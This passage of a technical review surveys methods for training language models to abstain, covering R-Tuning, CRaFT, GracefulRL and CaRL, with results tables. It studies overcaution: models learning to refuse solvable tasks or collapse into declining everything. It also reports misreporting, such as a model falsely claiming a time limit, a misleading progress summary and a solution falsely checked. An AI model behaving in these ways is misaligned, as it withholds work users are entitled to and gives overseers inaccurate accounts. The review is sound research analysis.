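Suppose a training set has ten questions about the capitals of small countries, and the model gets four right. Those four keep their answers, and the other six are labelled "I don't know". If the model can't distinguish the two groups, it fits the labels best by giving "I don't know" a 60% probability on every question. A model that always gives its most likely response will then decline all ten, including the four it could answer. Zhu and colleagues call this a *static conflict*.

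A cut-off makes such conflicts hard to avoid. If a model gives the right option a 51% probability on one question and 49% on another, a 50% cut-off puts the two questions in opposite groups, even though the model's knowledge of both is almost the same.

Zhu and colleagues looked for static conflicts by comparing the model's internal representations of the questions, the lists of numbers it computes from the text. For each question labelled "I don't know", they found the most similar question that had kept its answer. Many pairs had a similarity above 0.97, where 1 is the maximum.

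This overlap doesn't prove that the conflicts cause over-abstention, but a control experiment by Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024) in *Defining Boundaries* provides more direct evidence. They applied the recipe to instructions instead of trivia, and tested whether models would refuse tasks that a text-only model can't do, such as dusting a bookshelf. In one version, they replaced the responses to training instructions that seemed beyond the model, about 7.5% of the total, with refusals. In the control, they put the same number of refusals on randomly chosen instructions.

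| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Refused infeasible tasks | Refused feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No added refusals | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| Refusals on selected instructions | 73.5% | 8.1% |
| Refusals on random instructions | 14.0% | 18.4% |

Training on random refusals made the model refuse more feasible tasks but hardly any more infeasible ones. In a smaller model, it raised refusals of feasible tasks by less than two points. Choosing the refusal examples carefully largely prevented the spread, but the feasible and infeasible tasks here, such as summarising an article and dusting a shelf, are easy to tell apart. Proofs may be harder to separate, because one that a model can finish may look much like one that it can't.

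### Answers learned during training

Labels can also go out of date during training, which is called a *dynamic conflict*. Suppose a model names a novel's author correctly in three of ten tries, so at a 50% cut-off the label is "I don't know". Fine-tuning on other literature questions then helps the model recall facts it had half learned, and it now names the author correctly in seven of ten tries. The label stays the same, so further training teaches the model to decline a question it can answer.

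Zhu and colleagues estimated how often this happens by giving a model a short round of practice, which they call rehearsal training. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on about 1,000 questions that it already answered almost perfectly, so it got practice but few new facts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the model had started below 50% correctness on 5,175 of about 14,000 questions, and it improved on 69% of them. On TriviaQA, it improved on only 12% of such questions.

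The 69% figure may overstate the problem. Correctness on MMLU is the probability the model assigns to the right option, and any increase counts, however small. If the probabilities had drifted at random, about half would have risen. On TriviaQA, correctness is the share of right answers in ten tries, so many small changes don't register. Neither figure measures how many questions went from unsolvable to solvable.

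### CRaFT

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, removes the examples most likely to conflict. To deal with dynamic conflicts, it first runs the practice round and drops questions that the model initially failed but then got better at. To reduce static conflicts, it then ranks the remaining questions by the model's certainty, measured by how concentrated the model's probabilities are or how closely its ten answers agree. It keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain.

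One drawback is that the "I don't know" group tends to exclude questions on which the model is confidently wrong, which are among those where a user most needs it to decline.

The results for Llama 3 are as follows.

| | MMLU: correct | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: declined | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
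| Trained on answers only | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0% | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% |
| Standard recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

CRaFT made the model decline to answer more often than the standard recipe did, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a fix for over-abstention. On MMLU, it gave 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and nearly 11 fewer correct ones. Across two models and four test sets, it gave fewer correct answers than the standard recipe in seven of eight comparisons, along with fewer wrong ones.

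CRaFT comes out ahead because of how they combine the two figures. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score works out as

correct − k × wrong,

where k is the ratio of right to wrong answers before training. For Llama 3 on MMLU, k is about 2, which gives CRaFT 34.0 and the standard recipe 20.4. This is the three-outcome reward with λ = 2, and its attempt threshold of 67% equals the model's original accuracy. The score therefore penalizes errors more heavily the better the model was to begin with. At λ = 1, CRaFT's lead shrinks to 43.7 against 42.3, and if an error costs less than about 0.88 points, the standard recipe is better.

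Filtering by certainty alone raised the MMLU score from 20.4 to 27.2, and filtering by the practice round alone raised it to 25.0. Both filters seem to help under this penalty. But Zhu and colleagues don't compare CRaFT with a version of the standard recipe that declines equally often, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better choices about when to decline and how much from declining more often.

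The TriviaQA figures also suggest that conflicting labels aren't the only problem. Training on answers alone, with no "I don't know" examples, lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 12 points. The standard recipe lowered it by 21 points, so perhaps half of that loss came from fine-tuning itself. Both the standard recipe and CRaFT also used four "I don't know" examples for every answered question, and this mixture may itself encourage the model to decline.

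### Four ways to write the labels

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2, in its chat version with 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Half were questions it had answered correctly. They compared four kinds of label:

- **Absolute** is the method described earlier, with either a correct answer or a fixed apology.
- **Confidence-Num** adds a percentage to each answer, such as "I'm about 90% confident".
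- **Confidence-Verb** uses words instead, from "I'm absolutely certain" down to "I'm really not sure about this, but".
- **Multisample** trains on all ten sampled responses to each question and replaces only the wrong ones with an apology.

They also tested the untrained model with a prompt that allowed it to decline. The last column covers a second set of questions, which they did not use for training.

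| | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy | Over-conservativeness on new question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 5.0% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% | 9.8% |
| Confidence-Num | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% | 12.2% |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% | 13.6% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

Adding a verbal statement of doubt raised prudence by 11 points over the Absolute method, while over-conservativeness rose by less than one point. This is plausibly because a question the model gets right in two of ten tries no longer has the same kind of label as one it always gets right. Accuracy stayed close to the 73.7% measured before training, but the Confidence-Verb model declined about 11 of every 100 questions it had previously answered correctly. It must have made up for most of these by getting other questions right, or by including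 the right answer alongside a disclaimer, which counts towards accuracy.

The model trained with Multisample declined most often. If the model gets a question right nine times in ten, the training set contains nine answers and one "I don't know" response for it. A model that learns those proportions and then gives its most likely response will decline roughly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is a cut-off near 50%, compared with 10% for the Absolute method. Yang and colleagues confirmed that raising Absolute's cut-off increases both prudence and over-conservativeness.

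A small amount of new data can greatly change how far this caution spreads. The Multisample model seldom declined MMLU questions at first. After the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 from TriviaQA, its over-conservativeness rose from 4% to 45% and its accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. The same addition raised the Confidence-Verb model's over-conservativeness only from 1% to 5%, but its prudence was much lower, at 15% compared with the Multisample model's 79%.

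Measured helpfulness fell only slightly. GPT-4 rated responses to 1,320 requests for summaries, code, creative writing and other tasks on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 8.62 before training, 8.61 for Confidence-Verb and 8.56 for Multisample. Ratings for code fell from 6.11 to about 5.70, although a second automatic judge found little change. But the test left out the training instruction that told the model it could decline, so it gives little idea of how helpful the model would be when a user or developer includes such an instruction.

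Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop in performance. In their experiment with selected refusals, the model's win rate against a reference chatbot fell from 55% to 44%. Refusals of feasible tasks rose by only about one percentage point, so they can't explain most of the drop.

How much accuracy a model loses seems to depend heavily on the details of the training recipe. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Yang and colleagues' Confidence-Verb labels reduced accuracy on TriviaQA by one point, while the standard recipe in Zhu and colleagues' experiment reduced it by 13. We can't tell which choice caused the gap, because the studies differ in their labels, mixture of examples, training settings and how they mark answers.

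### Labels from memory, questions with documents

A model's ability also depends on the information in its prompt. Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, but R-Tuning's labels come from a model answering from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the training carries over to such systems, using Qwen2.5-7B. The paper classed a question as one the model should answer if the model could usually answer it without documents, and measured how often the model declined such questions.

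| Solvable questions declined | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Trained with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents made even the untrained model decline questions that it could answer from memory, and R-Tuning nearly doubled the rate of these refusals. R-Tuning still raised the overall share of right decisions in that setting from 29% to 46%, because the model also declined more questions that it would have got wrong.

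The last row shows a remedy in which the training prompts include irrelevant documents, and the model learns to answer anyway if it knows the answer. This raised the share of right decisions to 62% when all the documents were irrelevant. But when a relevant document was present, which never happened in training, the model declined 17% of the questions it could have answered from memory, and its share of right decisions fell from 86% before training to 79%.

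Zhou and colleagues got a better balance by using a rule outside the model to make part of the decision. The rule compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. It uses the model's answer from memory if that looks reliable, and considers declining only if neither memory nor the documents seem to support an answer. In an artificial test where every document was irrelevant, combining this rule with the model trained on irrelevant documents reduced unnecessary refusals to 17.6%, compared with 46.2% under a simple uncertainty cut-off.

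### Tracing abstention to individual examples

CRaFT discards troublesome examples, but a developer could instead rewrite them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It uses training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour, in this case declining to answer 300 test questions, most of which had a false premise or no known answer.

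The researchers used an influence function to estimate how the model's probability of giving the desired refusals would change if one example counted slightly more in training. One example estimated to make these refusals less likely paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a response that compared them. The researchers ranked the examples by estimated influence and selected 2.5% at each end. They then retrained the models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses with abstentions or direct answers.

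Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting them had much larger effects. The models declined more when the examples were rewritten as abstentions and less when they were rewritten as direct answers. Deletion likely had less effect because it removes a bad example without showing the model what to do instead.

For the largest model, OLMo2-7B, rewriting responses as abstentions gave these results.

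| | Unanswerable questions declined | Share of abstentions that were justified | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 46.9% | 77.0% | 70.1% |
| Random examples rewritten | 50.2% | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| Examples that most discouraged declining rewritten | 63.3% | 67.7% | 70.0% |

The model declined many more unanswerable questions but didn't make more correct decisions overall, so it must have gained roughly one unjustified abstention for each justified one, although Luo and colleagues describe the increase in over-abstention as minor. Choosing influential examples made the training more powerful but didn't remove this trade-off.

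The method might be more useful in reverse, with a developer searching for the "I don't know" examples that most encourage a model to decline solvable questions and replacing them with answers. Luo and colleagues did not test this, and most of their target questions were ones nobody could answer, not tasks at the limit of the model's ability.

### Labels for a changing model

Labels fixed before training describe the model as it was then, and they can become outdated as training changes it. CRaFT's practice round predicts some of the changes, but a developer could also pause partway through training, test the model again and update the labels. For 8,000 trivia questions with ten tries each, every update would take 80,000 short responses. Updating the labels for coding tasks that take hours would require far more compute.

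Labels can also go out of date after training, when a developer gives a model new tools. Zhang and colleagues class "Book a flight for me next month" as infeasible, which is right for a model that only produces text, but an agent with a web browser could do it. If the agent still says "I can't" because of its earlier training, that is the same kind of false denial Hurst's user got when asking for the time. Nobody has traced the denials Hurst's user got to labels like these, though.

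A yes-or-no label also cannot represent a partial solution. If a program passes nine of its ten tests, the standard recipe marks it wrong and replaces it with "I don't know", which trains the model to withhold nearly finished work. Confidence-Verb keeps some uncertain answers, but every answer in its training examples is correct, so the examples don't train the model to give incomplete work with an accurate warning. A better label might keep the program and add that it fails on empty input. The developer would need a check that identifies the fault and a way to avoid teaching the model to reproduce it.

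Reinforcement learning avoids labels that go out of date because it scores the current model's own attempts, but it can still push a model towards declining everything.

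## Why reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline everything, and the remedies

Reinforcement learning with a three-outcome reward can train a model to decline problems that it could have learned to solve. Suppose a model solves 20% of its training problems, and earns 1 point for a success, 0.4 for declining and 0 for an error. An attempt earns 0.2 points on average, less than declining, so training makes the model decline more often. With practice it might have reached 80%, well above the 40% success rate at which attempting earns as much as declining. But once the model declines everything, it has no attempts to learn from.

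The reward ranks the outcomes sensibly, since solving 80% of the problems would earn twice as much as declining them all. The model can still learn to decline everything because each training step compares attempting with declining at the model's present ability, without accounting for what it could learn later.

### How the collapse happens

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse in a maze game called SafeMaze. The player is a small neural network, not a language model, and has 50 steps to reach a goal on a 15 × 15 grid. Hitting a wall or running out of steps counts as an error. The network can instead follow a clear passage to a safe square, which counts as declining. Every maze has a route to the goal within 50 steps, so a good enough player would never need to decline.

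With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, networks trained with group relative policy optimisation or a similar algorithm, RLOO, went to the safe square every time within a few training steps. Lowering the reward helped only within a narrow range. At 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and kept making errors. At 0.2, a reward close to the network's initial success rate, it still succeeded some of the time but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and every higher value tested, it ended up always going to the safe square. A bonus for varied behaviour, which developers often use to keep a model exploring, did not preserve any success.

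In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, only the model trained at λ = 20, where the attempt threshold is about 95%, declined everything. This collapse seems most likely when the attempt threshold is far above the model's success rate early in training.

Declining is also easier to learn than solving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. On trivia questions, one model's error rate fell steeply in the first 40 training steps while its accuracy barely moved, and accuracy climbed only after the error rate had levelled off. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%, so the model still had reason to keep answering during the slower second stage.

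Algorithms that compare several responses to the same problem can add to the pressure to decline early in training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and an error earns −1. If seven of eight responses are wrong and one declines, the algorithm subtracts the average reward, which leaves the refusal with +0.875 and each wrong answer with −0.125. *KARL* reports that groups like this, with errors and refusals but no right answers, dominate what the model learns about declining. Refusals are favoured in all of these groups if declining earns more than an error. Once every response is a refusal, every reward equals the average and learning stops.

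The signal fades even before that point. Picture a simple model with one adjustable score for each outcome, which a softmax function converts into probabilities: s for success, d for declining and e for error. If declining earns c, the expected reward is s + cd, and training pushes the success score up by an amount proportional to

s × (1 − s − cd).

With c = 0.4, s = 0.2, d = 0.2 and e = 0.6, this comes to 0.144. If the model almost always declines, with s = 0.01, d = 0.98 and e = 0.01, it is about 0.006. The push still favours success but is 24 times weaker. Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this result for language models. As the probability of one outcome approaches 100%, the training signal shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the other two.

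Chance makes the problem worse, because a real algorithm trains on only a sample of responses. At a success rate of 1%, nearly three-quarters of groups of 32 responses contain no successes.

### An objective that keeps the model trying

GracefulRL, the remedy that Arora and colleagues propose, replaces the expected reward with

(1 − c) log s + c log(1 − e).

The first term favours success, and the second favours avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by declining. A logarithm falls without limit as the number inside it approaches zero, so a model loses more and more as success becomes rarer. In the example where the model declines 98% of the time, the push on the success score is now

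(1 − c)(1 − s) + c × se / (1 − e) ≈ 0.594,

or about 100 times the push under expected reward.

The algorithm gets this effect by giving rare successes more weight. Ignoring a small smoothing constant, it divides a credit of 1 − c among the successes in a group, and a credit of c among all responses that are not errors. With c = 0.4, a lone success among 32 responses receives all 0.6 of the first credit, while 16 successes would receive less than 0.04 each.

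The new objective also changes which behaviour is optimal. Suppose every attempt at a problem has the same chance p of success. When p is below c, always declining gives the highest expected reward, but GracefulRL's objective is highest if the model still attempts the problem with probability (1 − c) / (1 − p). For p = 0.2 and c = 0.4, that means attempting 75% of the time, which earns 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.4 for always declining. The model gives up some reward now in order to keep learning. When p is above c, both objectives favour always attempting.

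GracefulRL can't help if the sample contains no successes, because the first term then has nothing to reinforce and training only encourages declining. In SafeMaze with c = 0.8, GracefulRL collapsed when the network made 16 or 32 attempts per maze, and kept some success only with 64 attempts. The proof that GracefulRL's training signal stays strong applies to average gradients, not to estimates from a limited number of attempts, so it doesn't rule out such collapses.

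With 64 attempts per maze, GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than two stronger baselines across three training runs. One was an algorithm designed to escape this kind of trap, and the other adjusted the reward for declining as the network improved.

### Adjusting the reward instead

Collapse is more likely when the reward for declining is above the model's success rate, so a developer could keep the reward below that rate. Arora and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems by setting the reward to a fraction of the model's current success rate. This led to the opposite failure, in which the models almost never declined. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had almost stopped declining by step 260. A model with 4 billion parameters at first declined about 30% of the time, but this dropped abruptly below 0.5% around step 850. By the end of training, it was answering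 about 57% of the training problems wrongly.

*TIAR* instead raises the reward for declining when the success rate is low. At a 20% success rate, the reward is 0.6 for declining and averages −0.6 for an attempt. This is reasonable if the model will never get better at the problem, but it strengthens the incentive to decline problems the model is only starting to learn.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar reward for search agents, with safeguards. A refusal earns more when the estimated chance of success is low, but the method sets a small minimum for that estimate, such as 5%. It also scales the estimate by a "courage" factor. To counter a collapse into refusal, it lowers the refusal reward by a penalty calculated over the whole batch of questions.

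A third option is to stop treating declining as a separate action. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* presents a theory of the "abstention trap" and vanishing signals that several earlier papers reported as engineering obstacles. Its fix resembles RLCR, in which the model always answers and states its confidence. The reward for being right must carry more weight than the reward for accurate confidence, or the model could again get more reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

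### Results on competition mathematics

To test GracefulRL on language models, Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They prompted the models to answer "I don't know" if they weren't confident or couldn't solve the problem. Each model learned five levels of caution at once, with c ranging from 0 to 0.8. A sentence at the end of the prompt set the level, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

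On 2024 to 2026 problems from AIME, an American school competition, the 4B model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the most optimistic setting and 8.9% at the most careful. Correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems at the optimistic setting, so it lost at least about 15% of its correct answers. The comparison also leaves out any accuracy that the model lost by learning five levels at once.

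Even so, the model trained with the careful setting attempted too many problems to maximize its reward. At most 17.8% of its responses were right and 8.9% were wrong, so at most two-thirds of its answers were correct. With c = 0.8, answering raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Declining every problem would have earned 0.80 points per problem, compared with at most 0.76 for the trained model. An objective that keeps a model attempting problems can be expected to cause some of this over-answering. For a user who values an honest refusal at half a point, the trained model could still score higher than one that always declined.

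In one comparison, at c = 0.4, standard training with RLOO taught the 1.7B model to decline every training problem, while the model trained with GracefulRL ended up solving 21% and declining 58%. The GracefulRL model averaged 0.44 points per problem, slightly more than the 0.40 for always declining.

The 4B model's range of behaviour is a stronger result. The share of AIME problems it declined rose by 73 percentage points from the most optimistic setting to the most careful. When Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty in the prompt and trained a single model to respond to it, abstention rose by only 8 points. The two experiments used different problems and wording, but GracefulRL's result suggests that deployers may not need a separate model for each level of caution.

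GracefulRL also solved more problems with fewer errors than RLCR models did when answers below a confidence cut-off were discarded. RLCR performed worse here than in Damani and colleagues' experiments. The 4B model's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell while its calibration kept improving, and the 1.7B model used only three confidence values: 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The result may therefore reflect problems with this version of RLCR more than with confidence scores in general.

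Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On questions from *AbstentionBench*, increasing c from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.472 to 0.677. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590. Because 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, declining every question would give an F1 score of about 0.62 over the whole set, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

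The trained model often gave reasons for declining as it worked. On one problem about marbles in an urn, it reached a contradiction, concluded that it had probably made a mistake and stopped. On another, it wrote that it could not finish "within the time allowed", although the prompt set no time limit. GracefulRL rewards only the outcome, so the model gets the same reward whether its reason for stopping is true or false.

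### Declining over several moves

In many agentic tasks, a model must repeatedly decide whether to continue, and a bad action may be irreversible. Arora and colleagues tested this with Minesweeper on a 6 × 6 board containing six mines. The model uncovers one cell per turn. Clearing all 30 safe cells counts as success, and hitting a mine or making an invalid move counts as an error. If the model runs out of turns before the game ends in success or error, the game counts as declining. The model can avoid further risk by choosing cells that are already visible.

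They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on boards with an eight-turn limit and tested it on 500 new boards with a 12-turn limit.

| Reward for a safe but unfinished game | Solved | Error | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.5, with RLOO | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A reward of 0.5 for staying safe raised the success rate by 10 points. Without that reward, the model made errors more often late in the game, when it had nothing to lose by guessing at an uncertain cell. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe also led the model to positions that were easier to finish from. But they trained only one model for each setting, and a reward of 0.25 did not raise the success rate, so chance may explain part of the difference.

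Every board could be solved without guessing, so the model could avoid mines without giving up. A research problem may have no solution that avoids guessing. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents, long agentic tasks, or training on responses collected from an earlier version of the model. They point out that the right fallback differs between fields and can be hard to specify. A coding agent's fallback might be to undo its changes, but a user might prefer to keep a half-finished program.

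### When a model never declines

A model that never declines has the opposite problem, because training has no refusals to reward. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show why a higher penalty for wrong answers may not help. For an attempt threshold τ, they give a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65 at a threshold of 65%, compared with 0.15 and −0.85 at 85%. The gap is one point at both thresholds, so if every response in a group is an answer, subtracting the group's average reward leaves the same values whichever threshold is used. The threshold affects training only if some responses in the group decline.

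CaRL (capability-aligned reinforcement learning) adds the missing refusals. Guan, Zeng and colleagues describe it in *Knowing When to Quit*, a different paper from the one with the same title that values abstention by what happens after the model stops.

They used Countdown to diagnose the problem. In this puzzle, the solver must combine three to eight numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Five open models almost never declined under a standard prompt, even on the hardest puzzles. Telling the models to admit defeat made two of the larger ones decline more often, but had no effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

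Between 57% and 68% of the failures, depending on difficulty, were plausible solutions with a hidden mistake. In one, the model used the number 6 twice, checked its work and reported that it had used every number once. Most other failures never reached an answer, and a few repeated the same steps. When models attempted puzzles beyond their ability, they typically produced two to three times as much text as when they declined.

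The 20% overreach and 3.4% over-abstention rates mentioned earlier are for Qwen3-32B, one of the five models. It made both errors more often as the puzzles became harder. It went from declining 100% of the puzzles beyond its ability to declining 30%, and from declining none of the solvable ones to declining 10%.

Guan and colleagues write that untrained models never decline, but in their results table, Qwen3-14B declines 8% of Countdown puzzles before training and Qwen3-8B declines 14%. The discrepancy matters because they use that claim to justify CaRL's main addition.

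### Turning failures into refusals

CaRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. Whenever the model gets a puzzle wrong, the method also creates a second version of the response:

1. It keeps the reasoning but removes the final answer.
2. It adds an apology and the words "Here is how far I got".
3. It has the model summarise what it tried.
4. It gives the rewritten response a reward of 0 and adds it to the training batch beside the original.

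Suppose eight responses include two right answers and six wrong ones. CaRL adds six refusals, making the average reward −0.29. The algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +1.29 for each right answer, +0.29 for each refusal and −0.71 for each wrong answer. The model therefore learns to decline this problem even though it had never declined it before. With five right answers and three wrong ones, the average would be +0.18, so the added refusals would receive −0.18 and training would discourage them.

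Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Countdown and also tested them on Sudoku, which wasn't part of this training. They compared CaRL with the three-outcome reward alone, and with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions and valid refusals. The table gives their accuracy figures. The declined and wrong shares are calculated from their reliability score, which gives half a point for a refusal. On Sudoku, the declined shares differ from the paper's separate refusal column, most of which doesn't fit its other figures.

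| | Countdown: correct | Countdown: declined | Countdown: wrong | Sudoku: correct | Sudoku: declined | Sudoku: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | | |
| Before training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 46.9% | 5.6% | 47.5% |
| Reward alone | 62.7% | 0.5% | 36.8% | 44.6% | 7.8% | 47.6% |
| Supervised | 59.1% | 33.9% | 6.9% | 0% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| CaRL | 61.0% | 36.3% | 2.7% | 46.3% | 30.6% | 23.1% |
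| **Qwen3-14B** | | | | | | |
| Before training | 63.3% | 7.9% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 9.6% | 39.6% |
| Reward alone | 68.2% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 48.4% | 10.6% | 41.0% |
| Supervised | 63.1% | 31.3% | 5.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 0.3% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 19.6% |

When trained on the reward alone, the smaller model almost stopped declining, and raising the reward for a refusal from 0 to 0.5 made no real difference. After training with CaRL, it gave nearly 24 fewer wrong answers per hundred Countdown puzzles than before training, and slightly more correct ones. When trained on the reward alone, the larger model did learn to decline Countdown puzzles, but this did not carry over to Sudoku.

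Supervised training worked fairly well on Countdown but very badly on Sudoku. Both models declined more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and got the rest wrong, although they had solved about half before. This is an extreme case of "I don't know" spreading to solvable tasks. The wrong answers mean the training probably also damaged the models' ability to solve Sudoku.

CaRL barely changed the 8B model's accuracy on Sudoku (46.88% before training, 46.25% after) and halved its errors. The 14B model also made half as many errors but lost 5.9 points of accuracy. That model lost 7.1 points when training gave no credit for declining, so part of its loss under CaRL may come from practising only one kind of puzzle. Some of the loss may also be chance, because the test had only 100 Sudoku puzzles.

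CaRL also reduced the 8B model's wrong answers on subjects other than puzzles, with little loss of accuracy. On GPQA's graduate science questions, wrong answers fell from 40% to about 23%, while accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.3%. On AIME 2024, wrong answers fell by about seven points and accuracy by 0.8 points. Responses also became 25% shorter on GPQA and 16% shorter on AIME. Guan and colleagues say that CaRL still needs testing where a model may lack knowledge as well as reasoning skill.

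CaRL offers little protection against the first trap, because a model that declines everything makes no errors to rewrite and has no successes to learn from. The models in these experiments began with success rates of around 60% on Countdown, above the 50% attempt threshold, so the experiments didn't severely test this weakness.

The progress summary could make a refusal more useful, but CaRL doesn't reward the summary's accuracy. In a published example, the model had to make 151 from eight numbers. Its best expression came to 89, yet it wrote in its summary that an attempt had "nearly reached the target". A solution existed, and the model honestly admitted that it had not found one, but its summary was misleading about how close it had come.

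### Using a separate filter

A developer can leave the model unchanged and train a separate filter to decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. Their filter was a second copy of the model, lightly retrained on 8,000 answers to judge whether a proposed answer was right. They then calibrated its scores on 500 other questions.

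The table shows results averaged over attempt thresholds of 65% and 85%, under the scoring rule described earlier. A model that answered every question correctly would score 0.25. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, not used in training.

| | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: answers that were wrong | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: answers that were wrong | NQ-Open: score |
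|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Untrained model's confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always declining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

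On TriviaQA, the filter showed more answers than simple calibration did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. This gain held in all three training runs, and it remained after the automatic grading was corrected following a human reviewer's check of a sample. On NQ-Open, however, the filter scored below a system that always declined. It had learned to rank right answers above wrong ones on NQ-Open too, but a threshold calibrated on one set of questions did not suit the other.

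The four reinforcement learning versions differed in how they grouped responses and presented thresholds, and none was consistently best. Each was trained on only 504 questions and 12,096 responses, while the filter used 2,000 questions. Arora and colleagues' 4B model had generated about 819,000 responses by the checkpoint they tested, nearly 70 times as many as each of these versions. The study is good evidence for using a filter when the training budget is small, but it doesn't show that a filter would beat a well-trained model.

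The results from mathematics favour training the model itself. GracefulRL did better than RLCR with a confidence cut-off, and Mohamadi and colleagues' Reinforced Hesitation gave more correct answers than a confidence-based model at λ = 10. But both were compared with methods that rely on the answering model's own stated confidence, not with a separately trained filter. A comparison of GracefulRL and a strong filter on the same problems with the same budget would be stronger evidence than any of these experiments.

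A filter can't teach the underlying model to stop trying. The system also still has the answer, so a developer could show it with a warning instead of replacing it with "I don't know". But the model has to finish an answer before the filter can judge it, and judging only the final answer is too late if an agent has already done something irreversible, as in Minesweeper, where each move had to be safe when the model made it.

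### Abstention that depends on the prompt

Training a model to decline may work only when the prompt includes permission to do so. Wang and colleagues improved two models' responses to questions with no valid answer. Qwen3-4B went from recognising 5.5% of unanswerable mathematics problems to between 74% and 78%, depending on the training version. They then trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

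The model had seen prompts without the instruction during training, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the failure. More likely, the model almost never declined those prompts, so there were almost no refusals for the reward to reinforce. CaRL's rewritten refusals might solve this, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. Their result comes from one experiment on unanswerable questions, so it may not apply to questions that are merely too hard for the model.

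Arora and colleagues kept the training instruction in their mathematics and *AbstentionBench* tests, so their results don't show what GracefulRL's models would do without it. Terven and colleagues found that wording can influence a model separately from the reward. When they raised the stated threshold from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered by a model trained with a fixed penalty fell by 2.2 percentage points, about as much as for a model whose penalty followed the threshold.

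Dependence on the prompt is useful to a company that wants to turn abstention off, for instance because its software can test every answer. It is a weakness in a general chatbot, since few users think to say that "I don't know" is acceptable. Wang and colleagues recommend putting that instruction in the system prompt. Without it, users may get the same confident guesses as before the training.

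## How training against harmful requests affects refusals on grounds of ability

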